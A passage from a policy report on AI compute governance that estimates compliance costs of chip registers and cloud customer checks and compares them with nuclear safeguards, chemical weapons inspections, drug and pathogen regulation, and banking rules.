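The cost of checking customers could drive ordinary ones away. A provider that spends $39 checking someone who pays $5 a month needs about eight months of payments to recover the cost. It might stop serving small foreign customers, who would probably go to a foreign competitor. A company renting 1,000 H100s pays about $17.5 million a year, so the provider can easily afford to spend a week checking it. The cost and the lost business are both good reasons to require checks only for customers above a minimum size.

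The foundry rule attracted much less public argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security had received 15 comments by 16 March 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's main trade group, had filed its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) two days earlier. Few companies run advanced fabs, and those that do can afford compliance staff.

Officials' first reply to the complaints about cost is that the rules cover few firms. This was true of the September 2024 proposal, which covered at most 15 companies, but not of the January 2024 proposal, which had no minimum size.

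They also argue that companies already keep most of the records. The low estimate for the January 2024 proposal assumed that half of the affected firms wouldn't need to spend time learning the rule, because many already collect similar information from customers, and that a fifth had already written an identification programme. The argument is strongest for quantities, which companies already record for billing, and weaker for information on who owns each customer, which is the most expensive part of the check.

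### What earlier chip rules cost

The largest measured costs of earlier chip rules come from lost sales. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed for China under the previous limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders.

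Matteo Crosignani and colleagues estimated in a 2024 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that US export controls had reduced the market value of affected American suppliers by $130 billion. The suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. Some stopped selling even to Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the researchers found no evidence that supply chains moved back to the United States or to friendly countries.

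These losses come from restrictions on whom a company may sell to, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a register of domestic data centres, but they are relevant to customer checks. A provider that can't tell whether a customer is covered may turn it away to be safe, as some of the suppliers seem to have done. An estimate of burden hours would not include that lost revenue.

### Filing the same facts twice

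The Commerce Department said its January 2024 proposal didn't duplicate any federal rule, but data centres could soon have more overlapping forms to fill in. On 27 November 2026, the Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of data centres, after a pilot that received only nine responses. The annual survey would cover about 1,400 filers with sites of one megawatt or more, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). A megawatt runs the servers for nearly 800 H100s, so the survey would cover far smaller sites than BIS's September 2024 proposal.

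If BIS revived that proposal, a hyperscale provider might have to report its sites' locations to both agencies. It might also report its European sites under EU energy law and file reports on the chips it exports to Malaysia. These reports would require different information about many of the same buildings.

The simplest remedy is to give each site one identification number and have agencies share basic facts such as its address, owner and power supply. BIS would then need to ask only about chips and networks. The agencies would have to agree on confidentiality terms first, because companies answer statistical surveys more freely when regulators can't use the answers against them.

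Agencies can also ask companies to report only what has changed. Under the September 2024 proposal, companies that had completed BIS's January 2024 survey wouldn't have had to repeat their answers, and a company with nothing new to report could have said so in a short email. If deadlines matched, a company could also count its chips once and use that count in every report.

Shared registration would save the hyperscale provider relatively little. If two more agencies each required their own register of its 50 sites, the extra 1,000 to 10,000 hours would cost between $118,000 and $1.2 million. Duplicate security assessments would be a much heavier burden on the small provider. Two more a year would cost it between $200,000 and $1 million, or 2% to 10% of its revenue, so the change that would help small companies most is for every agency to accept the same audit.

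## Comparison with nuclear and chemical plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the world's civilian nuclear material by counting, sealing and filming it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants. Proposals for international compute controls cite these two regimes more than any others. Their methods would work well for counting declared chips but much less well for finding undeclared ones, because hidden chips don't leave traces the way hidden uranium usually does.

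### How much material matters

IAEA safeguards are checks that a country hasn't turned peaceful nuclear material into weapons. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons accepts them under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The checks are based on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material a country would need to make one bomb, allowing for losses during production. Each material also has a detection time, based on how quickly someone could turn it into a weapon.

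| Material | Significant quantity | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The Washington think tank FDD (2017) explains that the quantity goal covers losses over an accounting period, usually a year, while the timeliness goal covers a sudden diversion. A plant could therefore pass every monthly check and still fail the yearly one.

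An equivalent for chips could be based on the draft international agreement's limit on training runs, which is 10^24 operations, or about 700,000 H100-hours. A country that diverted 1,000 H100s could finish a run of that size in about a month, so inspectors would have to detect the diversion before then to stop it. They would have nearly ten months if the country took 100 chips and three days if it took 10,000.

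These figures would soon go out of date as chips get faster. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1970, but 1,000 Rubin chips could finish the same run in just over three days.

### From blueprints to cameras

A country is supposed to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors use the plant's plans to see where the nuclear material will be and where they can measure it. NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear threats, explains that inspectors then compare the plans with the actual building and check that nobody has misused it.

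A fab could supply a floor plan and a list of its machines, and a data centre could supply its floor plan, network diagram and power capacity. The comparison with nuclear and chemical plants works well for a fab, which takes years to build and is hard to rearrange. But a data-centre operator can replace its servers in weeks, so a hall that inspectors approved for ordinary web hosting could hold an AI cluster by their next visit. The operator would have to report such changes in advance.

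Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, argues for planning a nuclear plant with inspections in mind, which reduces disruption and the risk of costly changes later. Builders could do the same cheaply for data centres now under construction, for example by sending all hardware through one loading bay covered by a camera.

The operator of a running nuclear plant records all the material that enters and leaves, and the country reports the changes to the IAEA each month. Inspectors check these accounts with the same balance equation that a chip registry would use for dies. The IAEA (2014) has said that this accounting, along with checks in the field, will remain central to safeguards.

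Chips in a data centre can be counted individually, like the numbered fuel assemblies in a nuclear reactor, so its records should account for every chip. A fab is more like a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder, because its yields are uncertain and every measurement at such a plant contains some error. Japan's Rokkasho plant, for example, was designed to separate up to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel. An error of 1% would be 80 kilograms, or ten "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one nuclear bomb.

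The operator of a nuclear plant lists everything on site about once a year, and inspectors check a sample. Plants that process loose material often have to stop and clean out their equipment first. A data centre could list its chips without interrupting its customers. Stopping 10,000 H100s for a day would cost about $480,000 in lost rent. But nuclear inspectors have better instruments. They can confirm what is inside a container by measuring its radiation, while a chip inspector has to rely on a serial number or a response signed with the chip's secret key.

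Between inspections, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves. Seals suit casks of spent fuel, which can stay shut for years, but AI servers need attention much more often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and faults in the chips or their memory caused more than half. A restart fixes some faults, but technicians would still have to break server seals regularly. Inspectors would do better to seal chips in storage and point cameras at the exits.

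Ansari argues that hardware controls on chips, like IAEA equipment, should be required only to reveal tampering, since no device can reliably prevent it. A government with a good laboratory could probably break into some of its own chips, but it would be much harder to break into thousands without leaving evidence.

### What IAEA inspections cost

IAEA inspectors spent 14,302 days on 3,136 field verifications in 2023, according to the IAEA. That averages about four and a half days per verification, or ten and a half days a year for each of the 1,367 facilities and other locations under safeguards. The work had a regular budget of €162 million and €28 million in extra funding. In 2025, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals (Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared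 responsibility* (2026)).

The IAEA spends about €139,000 a year per site. At that rate, an agency could monitor 500 data centres for about €70 million a year, less than the price of 3,000 H100s. This estimate is rough because many of the IAEA's sites hold little nuclear material and need few visits, whereas the draft international agreement would at first keep inspectors at declared data centres continuously.

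The IAEA has a core group of more than 275 inspectors, who each spend about 52 days a year in the field. A chip agency that assumed its inspectors would be on site every working day would hire far too few, because inspectors also have to travel, write reports and study records.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how the agency's analysts list every route by which a country could get material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. Routes that would take two years or less get more attention than those that would take five years or more, especially if they involve material that is nearly ready for a weapon. When the agency revised its method, almost every country affected could expect the same number of visits or fewer.

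The same approach would suit chips. A country with a large declared cluster could start a forbidden training run the day it decided to, and moving chips to a hidden site might take a few weeks. Building a secret advanced fab would take years and would probably fail without machines from ASML. Inspectors should therefore spend most of their time on existing clusters and chip shipments, and leave the search for secret fabs mainly to analysts using satellite images and trade records.

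### Iraq, South Africa and Iran

The IAEA's best-known failure was in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same site. The inspectors concentrated on declared material and in practice didn't go into those buildings. After the war, the United Nations gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered the programme.

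The IAEA responded by asking countries to submit plans for new plants earlier and by taking environmental samples, often by wiping surfaces to pick up tiny particles. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, under which countries report more of their nuclear activities and open more places to inspectors, often at 24 hours' notice.

Even in countries with the Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA can't always rule out undeclared nuclear activity. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 countries. In 61 others with the protocol, it could conclude this only for declared material. A chip agency would need to make the same distinction, because counting 10,000 H100s in a declared data hall wouldn't show whether an undeclared one nearby held 5,000 more.

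Environmental sampling, among the most useful of the reforms after Iraq, has no equivalent for chips. The IAEA reported that its inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites they visited in Iran in 2019 and 2020. A warehouse that had held 1,000 H100s would contain no such evidence once the owner removed them. Inspectors might find heavy power cables and a large cooling system, but those would show only that somebody had run a lot of electrical equipment there.

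South Africa is a good example of successful nuclear inspection. It had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991, and it revealed the programme in 1993. Inspectors used old operating records from its enrichment plant to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it had made. They compared this estimate with the amount South Africa had declared and found no sign that any was missing.

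A chip registry would also have to account for the millions of chips already sold. Invoices, customs records and old power bills could help a cooperative country show that it had declared everything. South Africa wanted nuclear inspectors to believe its declaration and opened its records to them, but this method would be far less reliable in a country that was destroying its invoices.

Inspectors can't verify nuclear material when a country keeps them out, as Iran has done. Iran hasn't let them into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, or explained what happened to its highly enriched uranium, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Before it lost access, the IAEA last estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, or roughly ten significant quantities. In July 2025,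 the agency reminded Iran that it aimed to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month (IAEA, 2025). By November 2026, it had been unable to check the uranium for 17 months.

Iran has also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Declaring a site is of limited use if nobody can visit it. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that the IAEA could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about material at several Iranian facilities.

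A similar gap in inspections would do more lasting damage to chip controls. If inspectors return to Iran and find the uranium, they can measure it and check whether any is missing. But 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.8 × 10^26 operations in 17 months, enough to train a model above the 10^26 threshold in the 2024 US proposals. Inspectors could return and count all 10,000 chips without learning that a model had been trained.

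### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates the safety and security of American reactors. A company needs the NRC's permission to build and run a reactor. An operating licence initially lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time.

No federal law requires a similar licence for an AI data centre or a fab. A licence would let a regulator shut down a site that broke the rules. But even a 2025 executive order meant to speed up reactor licensing gave the NRC up to 18 months to decide applications for new reactors, and Nvidia can release a new generation of chips in that time. A data-centre licence would therefore have to cover the building and its maximum computing power, so the operator could change chips without applying again.

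The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges a large power reactor more than $5 million a year, plus hourly fees for work such as reviewing applications. A data centre with 10,000 H100s earns about $175 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, so a $5 million fee would be about 3% of its revenue, but about half the revenue of the small cloud provider with 600 H100s. A chip regulator could avoid this disparity by charging per unit of computing power.

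The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has normally stationed at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They work there every day, can go almost anywhere without warning, and move on after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the company. The closest proposal for AI is the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators. They would study models, whereas reactor inspectors mostly check equipment and how people operate it. A resident inspector at a data centre could usefully watch hardware deliveries and repairs, but would need access to the operator's software to learn what the chips were doing.

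Regular inspection helped at the Fort Calhoun nuclear plant in Nebraska. In 2010 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that the plant wasn't ready for the worst flood its licence required it to withstand. The owner disputed the finding but improved the plant's flood defences. The Missouri River surrounded the plant the next summer, and the reactor stayed safe.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission missed serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the cooling water. Inspectors had seen warning signs, including rust that kept clogging filters, but nobody at the commission connected them. The commission had also let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection by several weeks. A resident inspector at a data centre could likewise see unusual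 repairs every week and not recognise them as a warning sign.

### Chemical declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in 193 countries. It also covers ordinary factories, because many chemicals used in weapons have everyday uses. For example, thiodiglycol can be used to make ink or mustard gas, and phosgene was a weapon in the First World War and is also used to make plastics.

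Governments send the OPCW yearly declarations about plants that exceed certain limits. The rules depend on how dangerous the chemical is and how widely industry uses it:

| Class | Declare above, per year | Routine inspection above, per year | Usual maximum visit | US estimate per form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | 100 g made for research or medicine | Any declared site | No fixed limit | 10.6 hours |
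| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne for most | 10 tonnes for most | 96 hours | 11.9 hours |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 24 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 24 hours | 5.3 hours |

The US estimates come from BIS, which collects the declarations from American companies and escorts foreign inspectors around their plants. BIS is also the agency most likely to run a register of AI chips, and it already runs one for chemicals. At $118 an hour, a Schedule 2 form would cost about $1,400 and a Schedule 3 form about $300. These figures exclude the cost of hosting an inspection.

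A chip agency could copy the idea of sorting sites into several classes, which no current US proposal for data centres does. It might require a short yearly form from a site with 500 H100s and quarterly reports from one with 10,000, and constantly monitor the very largest. This would be much easier on small companies than giving everyone the same duties. Ansari also reports that supporters of compute controls compare chips, as an ingredient of powerful AI, to the precursors, or weapon ingredients, that the convention focuses on.

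The chemical limits apply to each plant or site separately. This makes sense for chemicals, since two plants that each make 20 tonnes of phosgene can't combine their output without moving a dangerous gas. But two data centres can work together over a cable, so a class system for chips would have to count linked sites together.

### Inside a chemical inspection

Before the pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year: 11 at Schedule 1 sites, 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 19 at Schedule 3 sites and 169 at other chemical plants. Governments had declared roughly 5,000 sites open to inspection, so the average site would be inspected about once in 20 years. The convention caps inspections of Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants at a combined 20 a year per country, or fewer for countries with few plants.

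A 24-hour visit would be a sensible model for medium-sized data centres, since it would be long enough to check a sample of 300 chips. But if visits came only once in 20 years, most chips would be obsolete before anyone checked them, so the interval would have to be more like two or three years.

Chemical inspectors can also learn more from a tour than data centre inspectors can. Making nerve agent requires equipment that resists corrosion and protects workers from very toxic fumes, so an expert can often see that a plant isn't set up for it. A data centre used to train a forbidden model can look exactly like one used to answer customers' questions.

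The Chemical Weapons Convention has fairly strong protections for business secrets. A company can withhold information that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, much as a chip site could under managed access. Inspectors can set their chemical analyser to a "blinded" mode that reports only chemicals relevant to the convention, so they don't learn the recipe for a new drug. Similar software for a data centre might report only serial numbers and whether any training run exceeded a limit, but nobody has yet built a version that rival governments would both trust.

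American law adds further protections. Inspectors need a warrant if a company refuses to let them in, and they can't take samples out of the country. An official who deliberately leaks confidential business information can go to prison for up to five years. The President can also refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Other countries could easily use a similar exception to hide something, and negotiators of a chip agreement would face great pressure to include one for military data centres.

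The Chemical Weapons Convention's biggest success has been destroying declared weapons. Governments declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. The OPCW verified the destruction, with inspectors working at the main disposal plants. Inspectors could certify the destruction of old or forbidden chips in the same way. This would be much easier because destroying chips doesn't risk releasing toxic agents.

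Syria was the worst failure. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW oversaw their destruction but kept finding gaps in the declaration. Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017 and repeatedly dropped chlorine, which isn't on any of the convention's lists because it has so many ordinary uses. In 2025, after the fall of the Assad government, the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites linked to the programme, compared with the 27 Syria had declared.

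Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of violating the treaty can demand a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council vote to stop it. This is a far better rule than the one in the draft AI agreement, which gives the United States and China vetoes. Yet no country has ever demanded a challenge inspection, partly because accusing another government is a serious diplomatic step and an inspection that found nothing would be embarrassing. Inspectors probably need to make surprise visits routinely, so that a visit doesn't amount to an accusation.

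### Limits of the nuclear comparison

Some features of the chip industry make it easier to control than nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each item on the main international list of nuclear-related exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI regulation. This resembles the NPT's bargain, in which countries accept inspections in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Chips might be a stronger incentive, because buyers want new ones every few years. That incentive would be much weaker for China if it could make enough good chips itself.

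Nuclear inspections also offer a precedent for including Taiwan. The IAEA applies safeguards there, and its reports refer to "Taiwan, China". Taiwan's government might dislike that wording in a chip agreement, but the arrangement shows that inspectors could visit Taiwanese chip factories without any prior agreement on Taiwan's political status.

The United States and China would be harder to fit into the nuclear model. The NPT recognises them, along with Russia, Britain and France, as nuclear powers, and the IAEA inspects only selected civilian sites in those five countries. The agency concentrates on countries that have promised not to build bombs, whereas an AI agreement would have to concentrate on the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers. There are few nuclear precedents for giving foreign inspectors wide access to either country's most valuable technology.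 Arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow come closer, but they mostly covered government-owned missiles and bombers.

Civilian nuclear fuel also needs further processing before it can be used in a weapon. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5% or less, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. Inspectors have a chance to notice the fuel being moved and processed. Because an H100 can switch within hours from serving a bank's customers to helping train a forbidden model, without leaving its rack, even a perfect count of chips would provide much less reassurance than a perfect count of plutonium.

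The result of the misuse is also easier to spread. Ansari points out that people can copy a trained model but not nuclear material, although the largest models take up terabytes, which makes them somewhat easier to catch in transit. Inspectors who found a stolen bomb could take it away, but if they found and deleted a forbidden model, they couldn't be sure there wasn't another copy.

The nuclear system also took a long time to build. The NPT came into force in 1970, and the IAEA didn't get the Additional Protocol until 27 years later, after Iraq had exposed gaps in the inspection system. Belfield expects AI institutions to take years or decades too, but argues that governments can build them in small steps, starting with audits and chip registers. Those steps are worth taking early, because an agency that waited for a similar failure might learn of the problem only after someone had trained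 and copied a dangerous model.

Chips wear out and become outdated, which would help a register that started late. Plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years, so the IAEA can't ignore a quantity that disappeared decades ago. A register that missed 10,000 H100s in 2024 would have missed the equivalent of about 1,100 Rubin chips today, and many of those H100s will have worn out by the early 2030s. But better algorithms will make the remaining chips more useful, and as their prices fall, they will probably pass to smaller buyers who are harder to trace. An agency would have to decide when each generation of chips was weak enough to drop from the register.

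## Comparison with drug makers, pathogen laboratories and banks

American drug makers, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and banks already register with regulators, keep records for them and let their inspectors in. Making this oversight work has been harder than setting up the paperwork. The drug regulator struggles to keep its inspectors, some laboratories have waited years for approval, and banks file millions of reports a year, partly to protect themselves from fines.

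### Drug plants

Companies that make, repackage or relabel drugs for the American market have to register their plants with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every year. FDA's *Requirements for Foreign and Domestic Establishment Registration and Listing for Human Drugs* (2016) traces this duty to a 1962 law and says the agency uses the register to identify plants for inspection. Companies review their entries between 1 October and 31 December, according to RAPS's *FDA Finalizes New Regulations for Drugmakers*.

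The official hours come from FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2024):

| Filing | How often | Hours each |
|---|---|---|
| First registration of a plant | Once | 1 |
| Review or update of the registration | About three times a year | 0.5 |
| First listing of a drug | Once | 1.5 |
| Review of a drug's listing | June and December | 0.75 |
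| Amount of each drug made | Yearly | 1 |

The total is 323,271 hours a year for 10,480 plants, or about 31 hours each. At the $118 an hour that the Commerce Department used for cloud providers, that is about $3,600 per plant. Three-fifths of the hours are spent reporting how much of each drug a plant made. The FDA first estimated 15 minutes for each of those reports, then raised the estimate to an hour after informal conversations. BIS estimated about 14 minutes for a foundry's filings, and similar conversations could help it check that figure.

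A fab could report its output of each AI chip in the same way. Unlike the current quarterly reports to BIS, such a report would have to include chips made for Nvidia and other approved designers.

Each drug plant has an identification number, and such numbers would be just as useful for data centres. The FDA publishes its list of plants and updates it daily, but publishing a similar register of AI clusters would help saboteurs. The FDA's *Drug Establishment Registration and Drug Listing Requirements* (2026) proposes letting a company register several drug-making locations as one establishment. A cloud provider that runs 50 linked sites as a single system would probably want the same treatment, though inspectors would still need every address.

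Manufacturing records take far more work than registration. For every batch, a drug maker records the materials, machines and steps it used, and normally keeps the record for at least a year after the batch expires. PolicyRisk's *FDA Reviews Drug Factory Record-Keeping Forms* (2026) reports that moving medical gases to a separate estimate removed 396,293 hours from the record-keeping estimate, more than the whole registration and listing system takes.

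The drug rules are a good way to guard against false yields. At each stage, the maker compares its actual output with the expected output, and a second person checks the calculation. The maker has to investigate any result outside limits it set in advance. Under the same rule, a chip packaging plant whose yield fell from 70% to 65% because a manager was selling good dies would have to explain the drop. The manager could still set very wide limits or invent a cause, so an inspector would also want to count the scrap.

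The FDA can block imports from a plant or ask a court to shut it down. Companies that lie to the agency can also face large penalties. In 2013 the American arm of Ranbaxy, an Indian drug maker, pleaded guilty to selling substandard drugs and making false statements, and agreed to pay $500 million.

A typical plant spends much more on fees than on forms. An American factory making generic drugs paid about $232,000 in fees in fiscal 2025. For pharmacies that mix drugs in bulk, the FDA set the fiscal 2026 fee at $20,726, or $6,829 for small businesses. It also charges them $20,486 for each reinspection. A chip regulator could likewise charge small cloud providers less and bill sites that fail an inspection for the return visit.

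### A shortage of inspectors

The FDA made 1,065 drug inspections in fiscal 2023, down from 1,671 in 2019, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. With 4,743 plants subject to inspection, that averages one visit every four and a half years, but some plants get several visits, so others wait longer. The FDA ranks plants by risk to decide which to inspect first, but because of its pandemic backlog, it has had to inspect some only because they were overdue.

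The FDA's main problem is keeping staff. Between October 2021 and June 2024, it hired 105 investigators into its general pool of about 230 posts and lost the same number. Some investigators travel up to 75% of the time. Seven of its nine posts in China were empty. The Government Accountability Office asked for a plan to deal with travel and workload, and still listed the request as open after the FDA replied in March 2026.

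BIS would have the same trouble, since many of the data centres it most wants to visit are in South-East Asia. It has asked for money to post more officials overseas, but hiring them will help only if they stay. A gap of four and a half years would also be far too long, because Nvidia went from the H100 to Rubin in about four.

The FDA has usually given foreign drug plants at least eight weeks' warning of an inspection, which gives them time to tidy up. It began testing surprise visits in 2022, and by May 2024 it had started 94 in India and 16 in China. Investigators often used to go alone, but the FDA sends two on surprise visits for safety, which uses up scarce staff. At one address in India, the investigators found that the company had gone out of business.

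The FDA avoids some inspection trips by accepting reports from European regulators, and BIS could do the same. For example, Norwegian officials could count the chips in a Norwegian data centre, leaving American inspectors free to visit countries whose governments are less willing to cooperate.

### Controlled drugs

Companies that make opioids and stimulants also answer to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). They renew each site's registration every year, at a cost of $3,699, and report their sales of the most tightly controlled drugs at least quarterly. The DEA has aimed to inspect them about every three years. Penalties can run to millions of dollars. Mallinckrodt, a large opioid maker, paid $35 million in 2017 to settle claims that it failed to report suspicious orders and kept poor records.

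The DEA also limits production. Each year it decides how much of each drug in the two strictest classes the country may make, and divides that amount among manufacturers. This is the closest American model for a cap on AI chip output, but its record is mixed. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the DEA raised the oxycodone quota by almost 400% between 2002 and 2013, while opioid deaths were rising. During a later shortage of the stimulant Adderall, the DEA and FDA said that amphetamine makers had sold only about 70% of their 2022 quota, leaving roughly a billion permitted doses unmade. A chip quota would need a quick way to reassign unused shares to other manufacturers.

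More worryingly, the DEA was slow to act on the sales reports it received. They showed where about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills went between 2006 and 2012, a figure the *Washington Post* published in 2019 after suing for the data. One pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, received nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years. A chip registry could fail in the same way unless software flagged orders like Sophgo's and someone had the job of asking about them.

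The DEA's storage rules are better than any yet written for AI chips. A safe for the most dangerous drugs must have an alarm and withstand 10 minutes of forced entry and 30 minutes of stealthy entry. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a data centre rely on perimeter alarms with a 15-minute response, but a thief who needs only 10 minutes would be gone by then. A sensible standard would require the barriers to hold until guards arrive.

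### Pathogen laboratories

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold anthrax, Ebola, ricin and other dangerous germs and toxins. To register, a laboratory describes its rooms, its staff, the germs or toxins it wants to hold and the work it will do. Inspectors visit before the work can start, and the laboratory typically renews its registration every three years.

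At the end of 2024 the programme covered 230 laboratories and 8,902 people. It carried out 196 inspections that year, or about one per laboratory every 14 months, a much higher rate than the FDA's. This is possible because there are few sites, and a list of the largest AI clusters would be similarly short.

The FBI checks everyone who will have access to the pathogens and repeats the check every three years. In 2024 it found 18 people ineligible, and the programme approved 4,210. The law lists the grounds for refusal, such as a conviction for a serious crime. People can appeal, but all four who did so in 2024 lost. The Diffusion Rule would instead have left each data-centre operator to find out whether a technician had ever worked for Huawei. A government check against a fixed list of grounds for refusal would be easier for the operator and fairer to the technician.

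A records check won't stop an insider with a clean record. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked with anthrax, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

Pathogen laboratories need permission to change what they do. In 2024 officials approved 960 changes, 551 of them to the aims or details of existing research. A cloud provider's customers can change what they run several times a day, so a regulator couldn't approve each use of a cluster and would have to ask only about very large jobs.

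New laboratories can wait years for approval. The Federal Select Agent Program approved one application in 2024 that it had received in 2019, and another from 2019 was withdrawn. The laboratories may have caused some of that delay, because they have to fix any faults before they can open. Even so, a data centre that waited five years for approval would open with badly outdated chips. Inspection reports have been much quicker. The programme says that all of them met the target of 30 business days from 2022 to 2024, and that 88% did in 2025, when a government shutdown delayed most of the others.

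For years, the CDC underestimated how long its paperwork took laboratories. Its *Agency Forms Undergoing Paperwork Reduction Act Review* (2024) put the total at 3,504 hours a year, or about 15 for each laboratory, and allowed one hour for a security plan. It allowed five hours for an application, although the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 1 Instructions* (2017) had put the CDC's version at up to 31. In September 2026 the CDC proposed raising the total to 8,919 hours, partly to correct earlier underestimates, according to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026). That is about 39 hours per laboratory. BIS's estimate of half an hour for a validated end user application also looks too low.

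A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and its staff can go to prison for possessing regulated germs without registration. Texas A&M University paid $1 million in 2008 after failing to report that its researchers had been exposed to dangerous bacteria. Such penalties are rare, and in 2024 the programme suspended or revoked no registrations. It reported no thefts and nine losses that year. Eight of the losses were due to poor record-keeping, and the laboratory recovered the material in the ninth. Many of the chips missing from a chip registry would probably be clerical errors too.

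Learn Laws reports that people have found germs or toxins at unregistered sites at least 100 times since 2003. In 2014, for example, workers found vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus. An unregistered laboratory that identifies a listed germ in a patient's sample has to report it, then either register, transfer the sample to a registered laboratory or destroy the sample. A chip registry could apply the same rule to a liquidator who finds 1,000 H100s in a bankrupt company's warehouse.

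### Research that stopped

The select agent rules may have discouraged useful research. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act* describes a study of anthrax and Ebola research before and after two counter-terrorism laws of 2001 and 2002. The researchers estimated that the cost of each published paper rose two- to fivefold. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that anthrax papers per $1 million of funding fell from 17 to 3.

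The rules can't explain all of that drop. The government greatly increased biodefence spending after the anthrax letters, and new laboratories spend a lot before they publish anything. The number of papers and researchers in the field also grew after 2002. The rules probably did some damage, but less than the fall from 17 to 3 suggests.

*Pathogen Security* recounts a warning from the scientists Casadevall and Relman that the rules for pathogen laboratories might hinder work on treatments and vaccines and so leave society more vulnerable. A presidential order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, acknowledged that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research. It called for a top tier of the most dangerous pathogens, so that officials could concentrate the strictest rules there. But 119 of the 230 laboratories now hold something in the top tier, so the tier hasn't narrowed the reach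 of the strictest rules very much.

Between 2015 and 2024, 105 laboratories left the programme. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the germs. Some of the others may have left because the work wasn't worth the trouble. Stated reasons may not show this, because a laboratory that gives up its anthrax to avoid the trouble can truthfully say it no longer needs it.

Universities would be the most likely to give up their chips under strict rules. A university with 1,000 H100s might sell them and rent from Amazon rather than vet its graduate students and host inspectors. A regulator would have fewer sites to watch, but academics who study AI, including its dangers, would depend more on the companies they study. Limiting the strictest tier to clusters much larger than a university's would avoid most of this.

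### Banks

Checks on cloud customers borrow heavily from banking. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) cites money-laundering rules as a precedent for making cloud providers keep records, verify customers and cut off those who break the rules. A bank records each customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number. If the customer is a company, the bank generally also has to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of it.

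When a bank suspects a crime involving $5,000 or more, it normally has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, part of the Treasury. It must not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from being sued for filing one. A cloud provider would want the same protection from lawsuits before it reported a customer that pays $17.5 million a year. Banks also report cash transactions above $10,000. In fiscal 2023 FinCEN received 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million cash reports from banks and other financial businesses.

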